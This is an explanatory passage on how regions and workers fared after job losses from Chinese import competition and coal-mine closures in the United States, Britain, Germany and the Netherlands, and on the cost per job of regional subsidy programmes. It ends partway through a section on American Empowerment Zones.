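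To measure a commuting zone's exposure, researchers first work out how much imports from China grew in each industry, as a share of what Americans spent on that industry's goods. They multiply each figure by the industry's share of the zone's jobs, then add up the results:

*exposure = Σ (industry's share of the zone's jobs) × (growth in imports from China ÷ American spending on the industry's goods)*

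Suppose Chinese imports grow by 30% of the furniture market and 1% of the processed food market. A zone with a fifth of its jobs in furniture factories has an exposure of 6 points, and a zone with a fifth of its jobs in food plants has an exposure of 0.2 points. Autor and colleagues also adjust for the share of jobs in manufacturing, so their estimates depend on what a zone's factories made rather than on how much of its workforce they employed.

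Imports also rise when Americans buy more of something. In a housing boom, for example, furniture imports and jobs at American furniture makers might grow together, which would hide the damage from Chinese competition. Researchers therefore use an instrument, a stand-in that should reflect only changes in China. They use China's sales to eight other rich countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia, to predict its sales to the United States, because an American housing boom should have little effect on what Germans buy.

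The method resembles the Bartik shock and can go wrong in a similar way. If new machinery were replacing textile workers in all the rich countries at once, the estimates could wrongly attribute the job losses to Chinese imports. Researchers have checked whether the exposure measure also correlates with changes in zones and industries before the imports arrived. In most of these tests it does not, which makes such errors less likely.

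Autor, Dorn and Hanson popularised this approach in *The China Syndrome* (2013). They studied 1990 to 2007 and found that exposed zones lost factory jobs without gaining enough other jobs to replace them. Unemployment rose, more people stopped looking for work, and the population barely changed. This surprised many economists, who had expected workers to move and spread the loss across the country. In a later review, *The China Shock*, the three reported that local wages were still depressed and unemployment still high at least ten years after the shock began.

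### Jobs came back, but the employment rate did not

*The China Syndrome* compared snapshots of each area's population, so it could not show whether the same people were out of work throughout. For *Places versus People*, Autor and colleagues linked payroll records from 43 states to census and tax data to follow individual workers from 2000 to 2019.

The table gives their estimates for a zone one standard deviation more exposed than average. That is a large gap, since the average factory worker in 2000 was in a zone only about a third of a standard deviation above average. The job figures are percentages of the zone's working-age population in 2000. Each true value probably lies within two standard errors of its estimate.

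| Change since 2000 | By 2010 (standard error) | By 2019 (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing jobs | −0.84 (0.17) | −1.38 (0.21) |
| Other jobs | +0.52 (0.57) | +3.49 (1.00) |
| All jobs | −0.32 (0.62) | +2.11 (1.04) |
| Share of working-age people in work | −1.36 (0.55) | −0.98 (0.59) |

Factory jobs kept disappearing for the whole period, and by 2019 a typical zone had lost about one in seven of the manufacturing jobs it had in 2000. Other employers made up for the loss only after 2010, and most of their job growth came after 2014.

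By 2019, exposed zones had more jobs than similar zones but a smaller share of people in work, because their population had grown faster. Suppose a zone with average exposure has 100,000 working-age people and 75,000 jobs. The estimates imply that a similar but more exposed zone would have about 104,200 working-age people and 77,100 jobs, so about 2,100 more people would be in work and about 2,100 more would be out of work.

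The fall in the employment rate is less certain than the loss of factory jobs. The 2019 estimate has a standard error of 0.59, so the true change could be anything from a fall of about 2.1 points to a slight rise. The rate may therefore have recovered fully by then. The evidence that it was lower in 2010 is stronger.

### Who filled the new jobs

Autor and colleagues split the 2.11-point gain according to where the workers came from.

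| Source of the change in jobs, 2000–2019 | Points |
|---|---|
| People who were under 18 in 2000 | +1.68 |
| Adults with no recorded job in 2000 | +1.04 |
| Fewer workers leaving for jobs in other zones | +0.29 |
| Fewer workers passing the age of 64 | +0.10 |
| More workers leaving employment | −0.42 |
| Fewer workers arriving from other zones | −0.58 |
| Total | +2.11 |

Young people account for the largest part of the gain. Exposed zones had no more children than other zones in 2000, and the influx began about ten years after the shock, so Autor and colleagues think young workers were responding to the new jobs. The gain among adults with no recorded job in 2000 came entirely from people born abroad, many of them in their first American job.

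These newcomers differed from the factory workers, two-thirds of whom were men and nearly four-fifths of whom had no degree. Graduates accounted for 1.92 points of the gain and women for 1.54. Employment of US-born white and Black workers hardly changed overall, while Hispanic and Asian workers made large gains. More than half of the added non-factory jobs were in health care and education, and many of the rest were in shops, restaurants and hotels.

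The new jobs also paid less. Autor and colleagues sorted jobs into three pay groups, using the inflation-adjusted cutoffs that split American earners into equal thirds in 2000. The lowest-paid group accounts for 1.31 points of the gain and the highest-paid for 0.12. Among workers without degrees, employment in the highest-paid group fell by 0.79 points.

Moves by former factory workers into other local jobs account for only 0.20 points, or about 6%, of the growth outside manufacturing. More than half of the decline in manufacturing came from young people who would once have started work in a factory and now did not, rather than from layoffs. Trade Adjustment Assistance could not have helped them because it required a job loss.

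### What happened to the factory workers

Autor and colleagues then followed people who already worked in manufacturing in 2000, the incumbent workers in this case. They compared 2019 outcomes for those from more and less exposed zones. For every 1,000 incumbents, a zone one standard deviation more exposed had:

- 12 fewer still in a local factory job
- 16 fewer working in another commuting zone
- 25 more in other local work
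- 3 fewer in work anywhere

The number working elsewhere fell, whereas models of spatial equilibrium predict a rise. Autor and colleagues suggest several explanations, including family ties and cheaper housing. Places that workers might have moved to may also have been losing jobs to Chinese imports. They cannot tell from their data which explanation is right. Among all workers, however, graduates became more likely to leave exposed zones.

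By 2019 exposed incumbents were almost as likely to be in work as other incumbents. The gap was 3 in 1,000, small enough to be chance, down from close to 10 in 1,000 in 2010. The damage to pay lasted longer. Exposed incumbents who were in the middle third of earners in 2000 were 1.9 percentage points less likely than other incumbents in that third to have reached the top third by 2019. About two-thirds of that gap was among people who still had local factory jobs, so workers could lose out without being laid off. Exposed incumbents who started in the top third did about as well as their counterparts elsewhere.

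These averages include many factory workers who kept their jobs, so they are a poor guide to what happened to those who lost them. For long-serving workers who were forced out, a better guide is the long-term loss of about 25% of earnings that Jacobson and colleagues estimated.

The 2019 figures also cover only people under 65, who were 45 or younger in 2000. They leave out, for example, someone who was laid off at 52 in 2002 and never worked again. In 2000, 12% of factory workers were 55 or older, and another 40% were between 40 and 54. The apparent recovery in employment may therefore partly reflect older workers leaving the sample.

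### What comparing areas leaves out

All these estimates compare more exposed areas with less exposed ones, so they miss any effect that the whole country shared. Suppose trade with China raised employment by 1 percentage point everywhere, because firms could buy cheaper parts, but also reduced it by 3 points in exposed areas. Employment in exposed areas would fall by 2 points, but a comparison with unexposed areas would show a fall of 3. If the shock instead reduced employment everywhere, the comparison would understate the harm.

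Zones also affect one another. When a furniture town buys less from a supplier in the next zone, jobs disappear there too, and that zone may be part of the comparison group. Estimates of the national loss, such as the figure of about a quarter of the decline in manufacturing jobs, depend on further assumptions about how areas would have fared without the shock. Consumers, including those who lost jobs, also gained from cheaper goods, which the employment figures don't capture.

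The rebound of 3.49 points outside manufacturing means that exposed zones added more service jobs than other zones did, not that Chinese imports created service jobs for the country as a whole. Autor and colleagues also left out the commuting zone that contains Silicon Valley, which was heavily exposed because it made computer hardware but gained an unusual number of well-paid jobs.

These problems matter less for the contrast between regions and workers, because the estimates for both use the same measure of exposure and the same comparison between zones. Jobs in exposed zones more than recovered, but the original workers' pay did not.

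### How soon other jobs replaced factory jobs

Bloom, Handley and colleagues (2024), in *The China Shock Revisited*, found that service jobs had, on average, offset the factory losses by 2007. They used confidential census records of almost every private employer outside farming. At the average growth in exposure, Chinese competition reduced manufacturing employment by 0.55% a year between 1997 and 2007 and raised service employment by 0.40% a year. The smaller percentage gain was enough to offset the losses because services had more than three times as many workers. The overall effect on jobs was slightly positive but too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

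About 40% of the lost manufacturing jobs were at plants that stayed open but changed their main business. A plant that had made electrical goods might start designing or distributing them instead, and its remaining jobs would then count as services. Autor and colleagues doubt that many factory workers kept their jobs this way. Their records would show such workers moving to services at the same employer, but few exposed workers moved to services at all. Bloom and colleagues could not check this because their data cover employers, not individual workers.

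To explain why they disagreed with *The China Syndrome*, Bloom and colleagues repeated its analysis and changed one choice at a time. Using a newer system of industry codes reduced the estimated factory losses by about a quarter and the estimated service losses to almost nothing. A later change, from three five-year periods starting in 1992 to the single decade from 1997 to 2007, more than tripled the estimated gain in services. They prefer their own choices but don't think either set is necessarily wrong. Because the result depends so much on the start date, it is weak evidence that the jobs came back quickly.

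The two sides disagree less than they seem to. The 2010 estimate for all jobs in *Places versus People*, −0.32 with a standard error of 0.62, is compatible with no loss. Bloom and colleagues, using surveys that record people where they live, also found that exposure lowered the share of residents in work. They suspect that commuters from outside took many of the new jobs, whereas Autor and colleagues emphasise population growth. On either account, local job counts overstate how well the people already living there did.

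Bloom and colleagues also show that the effect varied widely between regions. In areas with many graduates, including much of the West Coast and most big cities, the shock added about 0.5% a year to total employment. In areas with few graduates and many factories, mostly in the Midwest and South, gains in service jobs barely offset factory job losses. This difference accounts for about half of the gap in job growth between the two kinds of area. The share of graduates is therefore a useful guide for directing regional aid to the places least likely to recover on their own.

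### Why German workers did better

Germany faced new competition from China and Eastern Europe after 1990, but its exports to them also grew quickly. Dauth, Findeisen and Suedekum (2019), in *Adjusting to Globalization in Germany*, followed 2.4 million manufacturing workers for ten years each, starting in 1990 or 2000. Workers in industries with growing exports had lasting gains in earnings. About half of the gains came from higher earnings with the same employer, and half from moving to another firm in the same industry. Import competition had only a small effect on earnings overall.

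Some workers still lost heavily. Imports mostly hurt low-skilled workers, especially those whose experience was useful only in their own industry. People who lost jobs in mass layoffs also took longer to recover if their industry faced import competition, probably because similar employers were struggling too.

Dauth and colleagues found in earlier work that German regions as a whole gained more manufacturing jobs from exports than they lost to imports, almost entirely because of trade with Eastern Europe. As in the United States, imports led some young people to take their first job in services.

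The German case shows that workers already in an industry can share in a recovery when the growth is in work they know how to do. A machinist can move from one exporter to another without retraining. In exposed American zones, most of the growth was in hospitals, schools and shops, and many of the jobs went to graduates. Even in Germany, though, the workers who gained most were highly skilled, and the industries that gained from exports were often not the ones that lost to imports, so strong regional growth may not help a displaced textile worker.

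### What this means for regional aid

Autor and colleagues write that place-based policies "are likely to have complex targeting effects". Aid to exposed zones could help the original workers, who have become less likely to leave, but it could also help young people and immigrants who go where the jobs are.

Critics of regional aid can point out that exposed zones regained their jobs while the original workers still fell behind. If a government had created 1,000 jobs outside manufacturing and they had gone to the same mix of people as the actual new jobs did, only about 57 would have gone to former factory workers. That would be very poor value as compensation, even though the programme would look successful if judged by total employment.

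Supporters of local aid can reply that displaced workers stayed in the region, so aid could have reached them if it had come sooner and created suitable jobs. Someone who lost a factory job at 50 in 2001 was 60 before the recovery began. Subsidised jobs could also differ from those the market produced and come with hiring conditions, though *Places versus People* provides no evidence on whether such conditions work.

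A national benefit could have reached the same workers, so their low mobility mainly weakens the case for relocation grants. By 2019 the remaining harm was mostly lower pay rather than joblessness. Wage insurance covers this kind of loss, but the losses lasted far longer than most such schemes pay out.

If the aim is to keep a community going, the exposed zones did much better. They had more working-age residents, more children and more jobs in schools and hospitals than similar places. It is less clear how much the original families shared in this, because Autor and colleagues could not link children to their parents. They don't know how many of the young people entering jobs were children of factory workers. The number of young white workers entering jobs in these zones fell, which suggests that many were not.

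Autor and colleagues suggest that national benefits may have paid for part of the recovery. As factory workers grew old without moving away, they began to receive Social Security pensions and Medicare, the federal health insurance for older people. That money would have supported local clinics and pharmacies, and the children of their new staff would have needed teachers. They have not tested this hypothesis. If it is right, benefits paid to individuals helped bring jobs back to their region, but mostly for younger workers.

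## What became of miners and mining areas after closures

American areas that competed with Chinese imports eventually gained more jobs than they had lost, mostly in hospitals, schools and shops. Many mining areas have done worse. A mine is often the only large employer in a remote town, it pays far more than its workers could earn elsewhere, and other employers have little use for a miner's skills. Governments have responded differently to pit closures, with some leaving miners to find new work and others winding the industry down over decades.

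### Why mining is the extreme case

Companies can only dig coal where they find it, so many mining towns grew up far from big cities. In 2011, coal employed more than 36% of all workers in one American coal county in a hundred. The equivalent figure for construction was 14%. These figures come from *Transitional Costs and the Decline of Coal* (Colmer, Krause and colleagues, 2025), which used tax and census records to follow everyone whose main job was in American coal mining between 2005 and 2021.

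Full-time coal workers with at least five years in the industry earned about $92,000 on average in 2011 (in 2019 dollars). Other full-time workers earned about $77,000, although 38% of them had a degree and only 7% of the coal workers did. About nine in ten of the coal workers owned their homes. When a mine closes, a miner can therefore lose the job, a wage that no other local employer will match, and much of the value of a house.

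When a whole coalfield closes, all its miners have to change industry and start looking for work at about the same time, whereas a worker who loses a job at one furniture maker can at least apply to another.

### What British miners lost

Britain's coal industry employed 237,000 people in 1980 and depended on government subsidies. After a year-long strike against closures failed in 1985, the government began to withdraw its support, and a third of the pits shut within two years. By 1994 only 26 pits were working, down from more than 200 at the start of the 1980s, and about 90% of the miners had lost their jobs.

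Rud, Simmons and colleagues followed 2,152 people who left mining for good between 1979 and 1995, when they were 25 to 55 years old (*Job displacement costs of phasing out coal*, 2023). Their data come from an official pay survey that covers 1% of employees and tracks them even if they change employer or move. They matched each miner to a manual manufacturing worker of similar age, occupation, county and past pay, then compared the two groups from four years before the job loss to fifteen years after.

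Miners who found new work earned about 40% less at first and were still 20% behind fifteen years later. Including those without work, average earnings fell by 80–90% in the first year. The survey does not cover the self-employed, so the estimated total loss depends on how one treats miners who disappear from it. The table gives three estimates, with later losses discounted at 5% a year.

| Treatment of miners with no recorded pay | Loss over 15 years, in years of former pay | Share due to lower wages |
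|---|---|---|
| Leave out the years without pay | 3.9 | 100% |
| Count those years as zero, but only for miners who return to work within four years | 4.0 | 94% |
| Count those years as zero for everyone | 6.0 | 64% |

The last row is probably too high, since some of the missing miners must have been working for themselves. But even the lowest estimate is more than twice the 1.7 years of pay that American research found workers lost over twenty years after ordinary mass layoffs. The figures are also conservative because British manufacturing was losing jobs at the same time, so Rud and colleagues compared miners with people who were often struggling too.

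Lower wages explain more of the loss than time out of work. Some of a miner's pay was compensation for danger or the result of strong unions, and a miner who gives up danger money for a safe job is not worse off by the full difference in pay. Rud and colleagues say they cannot tell how much of the loss comes from losing this extra pay. But they estimate that people who moved into mining before 1984 gained only 5–10% in pay, which is far too little to explain a fall of 40%. Skills and seniority that had no value in a new industry seem a more likely cause.

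Earlier research cited by Rud and colleagues found that redundant miners, especially older and less educated ones, were less likely to move for work than people in other specialised manual trades. Another study found that only about 30% of people who were miners in 1981 had a job in 1991, and more than half were permanently sick or had retired early.

### How unemployment became sickness

Between 1984 and 1997, 170,000 men in the English coalfields lost their jobs, a quarter of all male employment there. Yet in 1995 Times Higher Education reported that the coalfields had fewer people on unemployment benefit than ten years earlier. Official unemployment in pit villages was 10–15%. Christina Beatty and Stephen Fothergill of Sheffield Hallam University estimated that the real rate for men could be 30%, counting those who were permanently sick, had retired early or were on government training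 schemes.

Benefit rules encouraged this shift onto sickness benefits. From the 1980s onwards, governments made stricter demands on people claiming unemployment benefit, while sickness benefits became relatively more generous (Sinnett and Norman, 2023, *Changes in unemployment and permanent sickness in England's East Midlands coalfields, 1971–2011*). Many claimants were really ill. In 1996, 33,500 miners were receiving sickness benefits for conditions linked to mining. But a lack of jobs could also keep ill people out of work. A man with a bad back might manage a light job at the pit, but have no chance of getting another if thirty fitter people apply for every vacancy.

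Beatty and Fothergill (2005), in *The diversion from 'unemployment' to 'sickness' across British regions and districts*, extended the argument to the whole country. About 2.7 million working-age adults were claiming sickness-related benefits. Beatty and Fothergill concluded from the large differences in claim rates between districts that there was extensive hidden unemployment, particularly in old industrial areas.

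The same research centre still makes these estimates. Fothergill, Gore and Leather (2024) report in *The State of the Coalfields 2024* that 11.3% of working-age adults in the former coalfields were claiming incapacity benefits in September 2023, compared with 8.1% nationally and 5.8% in South East England. At the South East's rate, about 195,000 fewer people in the coalfields would be claiming. The Sheffield researchers attribute part of such gaps to worse health and count the rest as hidden unemployment. They put real unemployment in the coalfields at 7.3% of working-age adults in 2022, compared with 5.8% nationally. The official measure for the coalfields in 2023 was 3.7%, slightly below the national figure.

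Their method assumes that people in similar health would work at similar rates everywhere if there were enough jobs. It does not show that claimants are looking for work, and Fothergill and colleagues say that most have given up on finding suitable work. The first claimants were mostly ex-miners, but not many are now. Competition for the remaining jobs pushed less healthy people from other occupations out of work, and later women as well.

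American research separates the effects of the economy and health more cleanly, because world energy prices can change what coal areas earn without changing anyone's health. In *The Impact of Economic Conditions on Participation in Disability Programs*, Black, Daniel and Sanders (2002) studied the coal boom of the 1970s and the bust of the 1980s. They estimated that when local earnings fell by 10%, payments from Disability Insurance, which covers people who have paid into Social Security, rose by 3–4%. Payments from Supplemental Security Income, which supports poor people who are old or disabled, rose by 4–7%. Economic conditions therefore affect how many people claim, even where officials must approve each claim on medical grounds.

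### American coal after 2011

Cheap natural gas from fracking undercut American coal, and mining employment fell by more than half between 2011 and 2021. Colmer and colleagues compared 29,500 people who had worked full-time in coal throughout 2007–2011 with 123,000 other full-time workers, adjusting for age, sex, past pay and other traits. Between 2012 and 2019, the coal workers lost 1.6 years of their former pay. They worked about a third of a year less and earned 17% less per year worked. Those who left mining earned about 30% less a year.

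For comparison, an earlier study of individual workers during the China shock found that those in heavily exposed industries lost about half a year's pay relative to those in lightly exposed ones, but did not work fewer years. Colmer and colleagues think the results differ because coal jobs are concentrated in a few regions and coal skills transfer poorly.

About 85% of the losses came in years when people still lived in the same commuting zone but no longer worked in mining. Coal workers who changed both industry and commuting zone did no better, earning about 34% less per year worked, compared with 30% less for those who changed industry and stayed. People who moved may have differed from those who stayed, so this doesn't prove that moving was useless, but it suggests that the main problem was miners' skills, which a relocation grant doesn't change.

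Changing industry may pay off better for other fossil-fuel workers. *Trapped or Transferred* (Hyun, 2025) followed 1.35 million Americans who left jobs in fossil-fuel extraction between 1999 and 2019, and found that those who stayed in the sector lost nearly twice as much as those who switched. This seems to contradict the coal results, perhaps because Hyun includes oil and gas workers, who may have more transferable skills or live nearer to other employers. In both studies workers chose whether to switch, so the comparisons partly reflect who had good alternatives.

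Coal workers received Social Security benefits for 0.37 more years than the comparison group, almost exactly the working time they had lost. Some of this was early retirement and some was disability benefits, since the gap was still 0.20 years among people born in 1960 or later, who were too young to claim retirement benefits. The extra Social Security income of coal workers' households was worth only 0.078 of a year's former pay, about 5% of what the workers had lost.

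A coal bust also harms people who never worked in a mine. Black, McKinnish and Sanders (2004), in *The Economic Impact of the Coal Boom and Bust*, estimated that every ten coal jobs gained in the 1970s boom added fewer than two jobs in local shops, construction and services, while every ten lost in the 1980s bust removed about three and a half. Estimates based on job gains may therefore understate the damage from a closure.

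Gordon Hanson, one of the economists who identified the China shock, has also studied coal regions after 1980. His work and other research on these communities find large falls in employment and wages and greater dependence on government transfers. Appalachia lost more than half its coal jobs between 2011 and 2016. In *Adjusting to the Energy Transition*, Krause (2025) argues that whether such losses last depends partly on how much people and governments invest in response, and in what. In *Local Labor Market Impacts of the Energy Transition*, Hanson (2022) recommends tying the generosity of unemployment insurance to joblessness in the local labour market instead of the whole state.

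### Britain's late regeneration

The British government invested in its coalfields mostly after the miners had lost their jobs. It introduced a two-year emergency package in 1992. In 1996 it launched the National Coalfields Programme, which was to spend £365 million cleaning up 56 former collieries and preparing them for new employers by 2007. A later government expanded the programme to 86 collieries, extended it to 2012, created the Coalfields Regeneration Trust to support communities, and added a fund for new businesses. European money also paid for training and land reclamation. A miner who lost his job at 45 in 1985 was 56 when the main programme began and would have been 67 by its original completion date.

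Beatty and Fothergill estimated that new jobs replaced only about one in four lost jobs between 1981 and 1991. By 2004 their research suggested that the coalfields were about 60% of the way to full recovery in jobs, thanks to national growth, tax-favoured enterprise zones and the National Coalfields Programme. In 2008 the Audit Commission, a public spending watchdog, gave most of the credit to the national economy. Of 55 coalfield local authorities, 23 fell in the national rankings for employment and economic activity between 1994 and 2007.

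Many schemes ran in the same places at once, so nobody can say with much confidence what each achieved. Sinnett and Norman followed small areas of the East Midlands from 1971 to 2011. Unemployment fell faster in the coalfields than elsewhere in the region, but the gap in permanent sickness grew. Places that had depended less on mining did better on both measures.

Fothergill and colleagues count 220,000 more employee jobs in the coalfields in 2022 than in 2012, although 40,000–50,000 of these probably come from tax changes that turned self-employed people into employees. The increase exceeds the number of coal jobs lost since the strike. Warehouses, often on old colliery land, provided 62,000 of the new jobs and now employ almost as many people as the mines did just before the strike.

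Residents have gained less than these figures suggest. In Yorkshire, Nottinghamshire and Lancashire, the three coalfields with the most new jobs, employment rose by 119,000 while the number of working-age residents born abroad rose by 70,000. Fothergill and colleagues think many older residents avoid warehouse work because it is tiring and badly paid. Coalfield areas still have only 57 jobs per 100 working-age people, compared with about 75 nationally, and about 350,000 more people commute out than in. Excluding students, 77.4% of working-age residents had a job in 2023, nearly three percentage points below the national rate. Another 90,000 residents would need work to close the gap, 10,000 more than were needed in 2018.

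Coalfield averages also hide the worst-off places. The table compares four pit villages with England and Wales as a whole, using the 2021 census and 2023 benefit records.

| Place | In work (% of those aged 16–64) | Out of the workforce through long-term sickness (%) | Claiming out-of-work benefits (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grimethorpe, Yorkshire | 65 | 13 | 23 |
| Easington, County Durham | 68 | 12 | 27 |
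| Maerdy, South Wales | 53 | 18 | 38 |
| Aylesham, Kent | 76 | 6 | 14 |
| England and Wales | 71 | 5 | 13 |

Aylesham has recovered even though its colliery site is still derelict. Fothergill and colleagues doubt that its well-regarded community projects are the main reason. The Kent coalfield was small, so neighbouring towns still had jobs when the pit closed, whereas around Easington and Maerdy one town after another lost its mine. Regeneration bodies are still looking for projects that can make up for these losses. In 2026 the Coalfields Regeneration Trust was proposing public investment in industrial units for small firms, and a minister told MPs she had met the Trust to hear more, according to Parallel Parliament's *Coal* (2026).

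### Planned closures in the Ruhr and Limburg

West Germany's hard-coal industry, most of it in the Ruhr, employed about 600,000 people in 1957. Cheap oil and imported coal then undercut it, but the last pit did not close until December 2018. In 1968 the government backed a merger of most Ruhr mines into one company, Ruhrkohle, which could close one pit and transfer its younger miners to another. From the early 1970s, older underground miners could stop work at about 50 and draw adjustment payments until their miners' pensions began. The union insisted that no miner should end up unemployed, and few did.

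Part of the decline was fast, with about 350,000 of the 600,000 jobs gone by 1970. Those early closures did little lasting harm to the miners because factories were short of workers in the post-war boom, whereas British miners lost their jobs when unemployment was already high. Some of the Ruhr's apparent success in managing closures is therefore due to their timing.

Coal subsidies cost well over €100 billion in total, much of it spent keeping open pits that would close anyway. Mining companies owned a great deal of land and were slow to sell it to new employers who would compete for their workers. Public investment in education has lasted longer. The Ruhr had no university until Bochum's opened in 1965, and the region now has more than 200,000 students. But unemployment there is still above the German average, and the former mining city of Gelsenkirchen has one of the highest rates in the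 country.

The Dutch government closed the mines of Limburg much faster, but it planned the closures and combined them with investment. In December 1965 the economics minister, Joop den Uyl, announced in the mining town of Heerlen that the pits would shut, and promised replacement jobs. About 45,000 people worked in the mines. The last pit closed at the end of 1974. The government supported a new DAF car factory and moved part of the national statistics office and the civil servants' pension fund to Heerlen. The state mining company became a chemicals producer, DSM.

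New jobs came too slowly, and the recession of the 1970s made the shortage worse. Many former miners went on to disability benefits, as in Britain. A pension fund could offer careers to school-leavers with office skills, but it had few jobs for people who had spent twenty years underground.

These regions differ from Britain's coalfields in more than policy, so the comparison is not a controlled one. The Ruhr is a dense cluster of cities with other industries, while Maerdy sits at the head of a narrow valley. The contrast is clearest for the miners, because German policy gave them either a job at another pit or an income until retirement. It is much less clear that planning made the Ruhr's economy stronger than it would otherwise have been.

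### Germany's coal exit law

In 2020 Germany passed laws to end coal-fired power by 2038 at the latest and to help the regions that mine lignite, a soft brown coal. The main regions are Lusatia in the east, the area around Leipzig and Halle, and the Rhineland, where a later agreement brought the end date forward to 2030. The package is explicitly meant to help both places and people.

The regions can receive up to €40 billion by 2038. Up to €14 billion goes to state governments for local investment, and up to €26 billion pays for federal projects such as railways, roads, research institutes and government offices. Workers aged 58 or over who lose jobs in coal mines or power stations can receive monthly payments for up to five years until their pension starts, and compensation if they draw it early. The budget for this is roughly €5 billion.

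About 20,000 people worked directly in lignite when the laws passed, so the regional money comes to about €2 million per worker, though this is not the cost per job. A fraction of that sum would replace the miners' wages for the rest of their working lives, so the fund is mainly for the regions' other residents.

Researchers cannot yet tell whether the plan works. Few projects had finished when the first official evaluation appeared in 2023. Most of the mines were still operating in 2026, so researchers cannot compare displaced workers with similar people who kept their jobs, as Rud and colleagues did in Britain. Critics complain that some of the early money went to nurseries and other local amenities that replace few industrial jobs. Defenders can answer that Lusatia's population is ageing and shrinking, so employers there will struggle to find workers unless young families want to stay.

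Germany has timed its replacement jobs better than Britain did. In 2024 the railway company Deutsche Bahn opened a large train maintenance works in Cottbus, in Lusatia, with plans for 1,200 jobs. Electricians and mechanics could move there while they still had jobs in coal. The size of the fund will matter less than whether many other projects offer work that suits miners.

### Older miners and the next generation

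Suppose a pit employing 1,000 people, 400 of them over 50, closes. If the 400 retire early and the company transfers the other 600 to another pit, nobody becomes unemployed, but the town has 1,000 fewer jobs for its school-leavers. The retired miners' pensions support local shops, but only for perhaps twenty or thirty years.

For the miners who qualify, early retirement works well as compensation. A British miner typically lost four to six years of pay, while a German miner of the same age could count on an income until old age. In Britain, Limburg and the United States, disability benefits in effect became an unplanned form of early retirement, on worse terms than a planned scheme. Claimants had to show they were unfit for work, which gave them a reason not to try a new job in case they lost the benefit.

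Early retirement doesn't help younger miners, who may need help more than older ones. Colmer and colleagues found that older American coal workers were more likely to stop working altogether, but younger ones lost more earnings in total. A 30% pay cut at age 40 can reduce a worker's earnings for many years. Rud and colleagues recommend retraining and help finding jobs in other occupations, alongside payments to cover the immediate loss.

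Almost all of Britain's former miners have now reached pension age, yet one in six working-age adults in the coalfields claims an out-of-work benefit. A generous pension for every miner in 1985 would have spared many of them hardship and might have slowed the spread of joblessness by reducing competition for other work, but it could not have provided jobs for their grandchildren.

Schools do not seem to be the main obstacle either. Exam results in coalfield districts are only slightly below the English average, but 34% of working-age residents have a degree-level qualification, compared with 44% nationally. Many young people leave for university and then find better jobs elsewhere. Public spending on education has worked for them, but their home towns have lost some of the people most likely to start or attract firms.

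People who stay do best within reach of a strong labour market. Between 2012 and 2022 employment grew by 31% in the Lothian coalfield, next to Edinburgh, and by 32% in the small coalfield of South Derbyshire and North West Leicestershire. It grew by 7% in South Wales, which has about 750,000 people and much longer journeys to work.

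## What regional job programmes cost and who gets the jobs

Britain ran so many schemes in its coalfields at once that nobody can separate their effects. Other programmes are easier to judge because a political accident or a rule change left similar places without the money. Economists have used these comparisons to study the Tennessee Valley, poor districts of six American cities, and factory subsidies in Britain and eastern Germany. Their estimates of the cost per job range from roughly $6,000 to $200,000, partly because some programmes work better and partly because researchers count jobs differently.

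### Counting the jobs a programme creates

Suppose a government gives $10 million to firms that then hire 1,000 people, and announces a cost of $10,000 per job. If the firms would have hired 700 of those people anyway, the money created 300 jobs at about $33,000 each. If 150 of the 300 replaced jobs at rival firms in the next town, the wider region gained 150 jobs at about $67,000 each. If half of those 150 disappear when the subsidy stops, each lasting job cost about $133,000.

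Surveys give a rough idea of how many jobs would have been created without a subsidy. From 1994 the federal Empowerment Zone programme gave tax credits to firms in six poor urban districts for employing local residents. In a 1999 government survey, a third of the firms using the credit called it very or extremely important to their hiring. Busso, Gregory and Kline, who evaluated the programme, assume that firms claimed about $2,500 a year per worker. If a third of the subsidised jobs were new, each new job cost about $7,500 a year.

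The Local Enterprise Growth Initiative supported small businesses in deprived parts of England in the late 2000s. The economists Elias Einiö and Henry Overman compared places on either side of the scheme's boundaries. Employment rose just inside and fell just outside, so the scheme largely moved jobs a short distance. Measuring employment only inside the boundaries would have made the scheme look successful.

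Federal investment in the Tennessee Valley raised farm employment until about 1960, when the subsidies ended. Over the next forty years the region lost all of the added farm jobs, so an evaluation in 1960 would have wrongly counted them as a lasting benefit.

### Factory subsidies in Britain and eastern Germany

Britain's Regional Selective Assistance paid part of the cost when firms invested in poorer areas. According to What Works Growth, a British centre that reviews evidence on local economic policy, firms had to pay 65% of a project's cost and show beforehand how it would create jobs. They also had to sell mainly to national or international markets, which made them less likely to take customers from other local firms, as a subsidised bakery would.

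Criscuolo, Martin, Overman and Van Reenen (2012) evaluated the scheme in *The Causal Effects of an Industrial Policy*. European Union rules on which areas may receive such subsidies change every seven years, so some areas gained or lost eligibility because a formula changed, whatever was happening to their economies. The study compared areas that these changes affected differently. In the later published version, raising the maximum subsidy by 10 percentage points increased an area's manufacturing employment by about 10%.

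The 2012 version put the cost per job at only $6,300. It found no sign that the jobs had come from nearby areas, and much of the gain came from lower unemployment. But all of the effect was at smaller firms, while large companies took the money and employed no more people than they would have otherwise.

Germany's main regional scheme paid up to half the cost of new machines and buildings at factories, mostly in the formerly communist east. Between 1997 and 2014 the government changed the maximum rate several times, usually downwards, and by different amounts in different counties. *Spillover, Efficiency, and Equity Effects of Regional Firm Subsidies* (Siegloch, Wehrhöfer and Etzel, 2025) uses these changes to compare counties. Cutting the rate by one percentage point reduced manufacturing employment by 1%, which matches the British result.

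The three economists described an earlier version of the study in a VoxEU column. A one-point cut in the subsidy also reduced employment by 0.26% in shops and 0.47% in construction, though neither industry received the subsidy. Counties that traded heavily with the affected ones lost factory jobs too. Municipalities had fixed spending commitments and a smaller tax base, so they raised taxes on business and property. Measuring only the effect on subsidised factories therefore understates what a programme does for the area.

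Siegloch and colleagues put the cost per job at about $19,000, while the earlier version of the paper put it at about €24,000. They found no evidence that jobs had moved between regions. The column also reports that people who benefited from the scheme gained about 96 cents for each euro of net cost to the government, counting changes in tax revenue and benefit payments. Unemployment insurance and cash payments give similar value. The subsidies did more to narrow the gap between regions, because cash payments also go to people in prosperous regions.

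When the subsidy rate fell, local unemployment tended to rise, but people did not move away or commute differently, so the jobs affected probably belonged mostly to people who already lived in the area. In the American areas hit by Chinese imports, by contrast, newcomers filled many of the new jobs. Subsidised German factories offered work that former factory workers could do, and eastern Germany had many people out of work. But researchers did not follow individuals, so nobody knows how many of the jobs went to people who had lost theirs when the old state factories closed.

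### Tax credits for poor city districts

The Empowerment Zones covered parts of Atlanta, Baltimore, Chicago, Detroit, New York and Philadelphia with its neighbour Camden. The average zone had about 113,000 residents, almost half of them poor. Employers could claim up to 20% of the first $15,000 of pay for each worker who lived and worked in the zone. Each zone could also receive $100 million in federal grants for projects such as business advice, training and housing.

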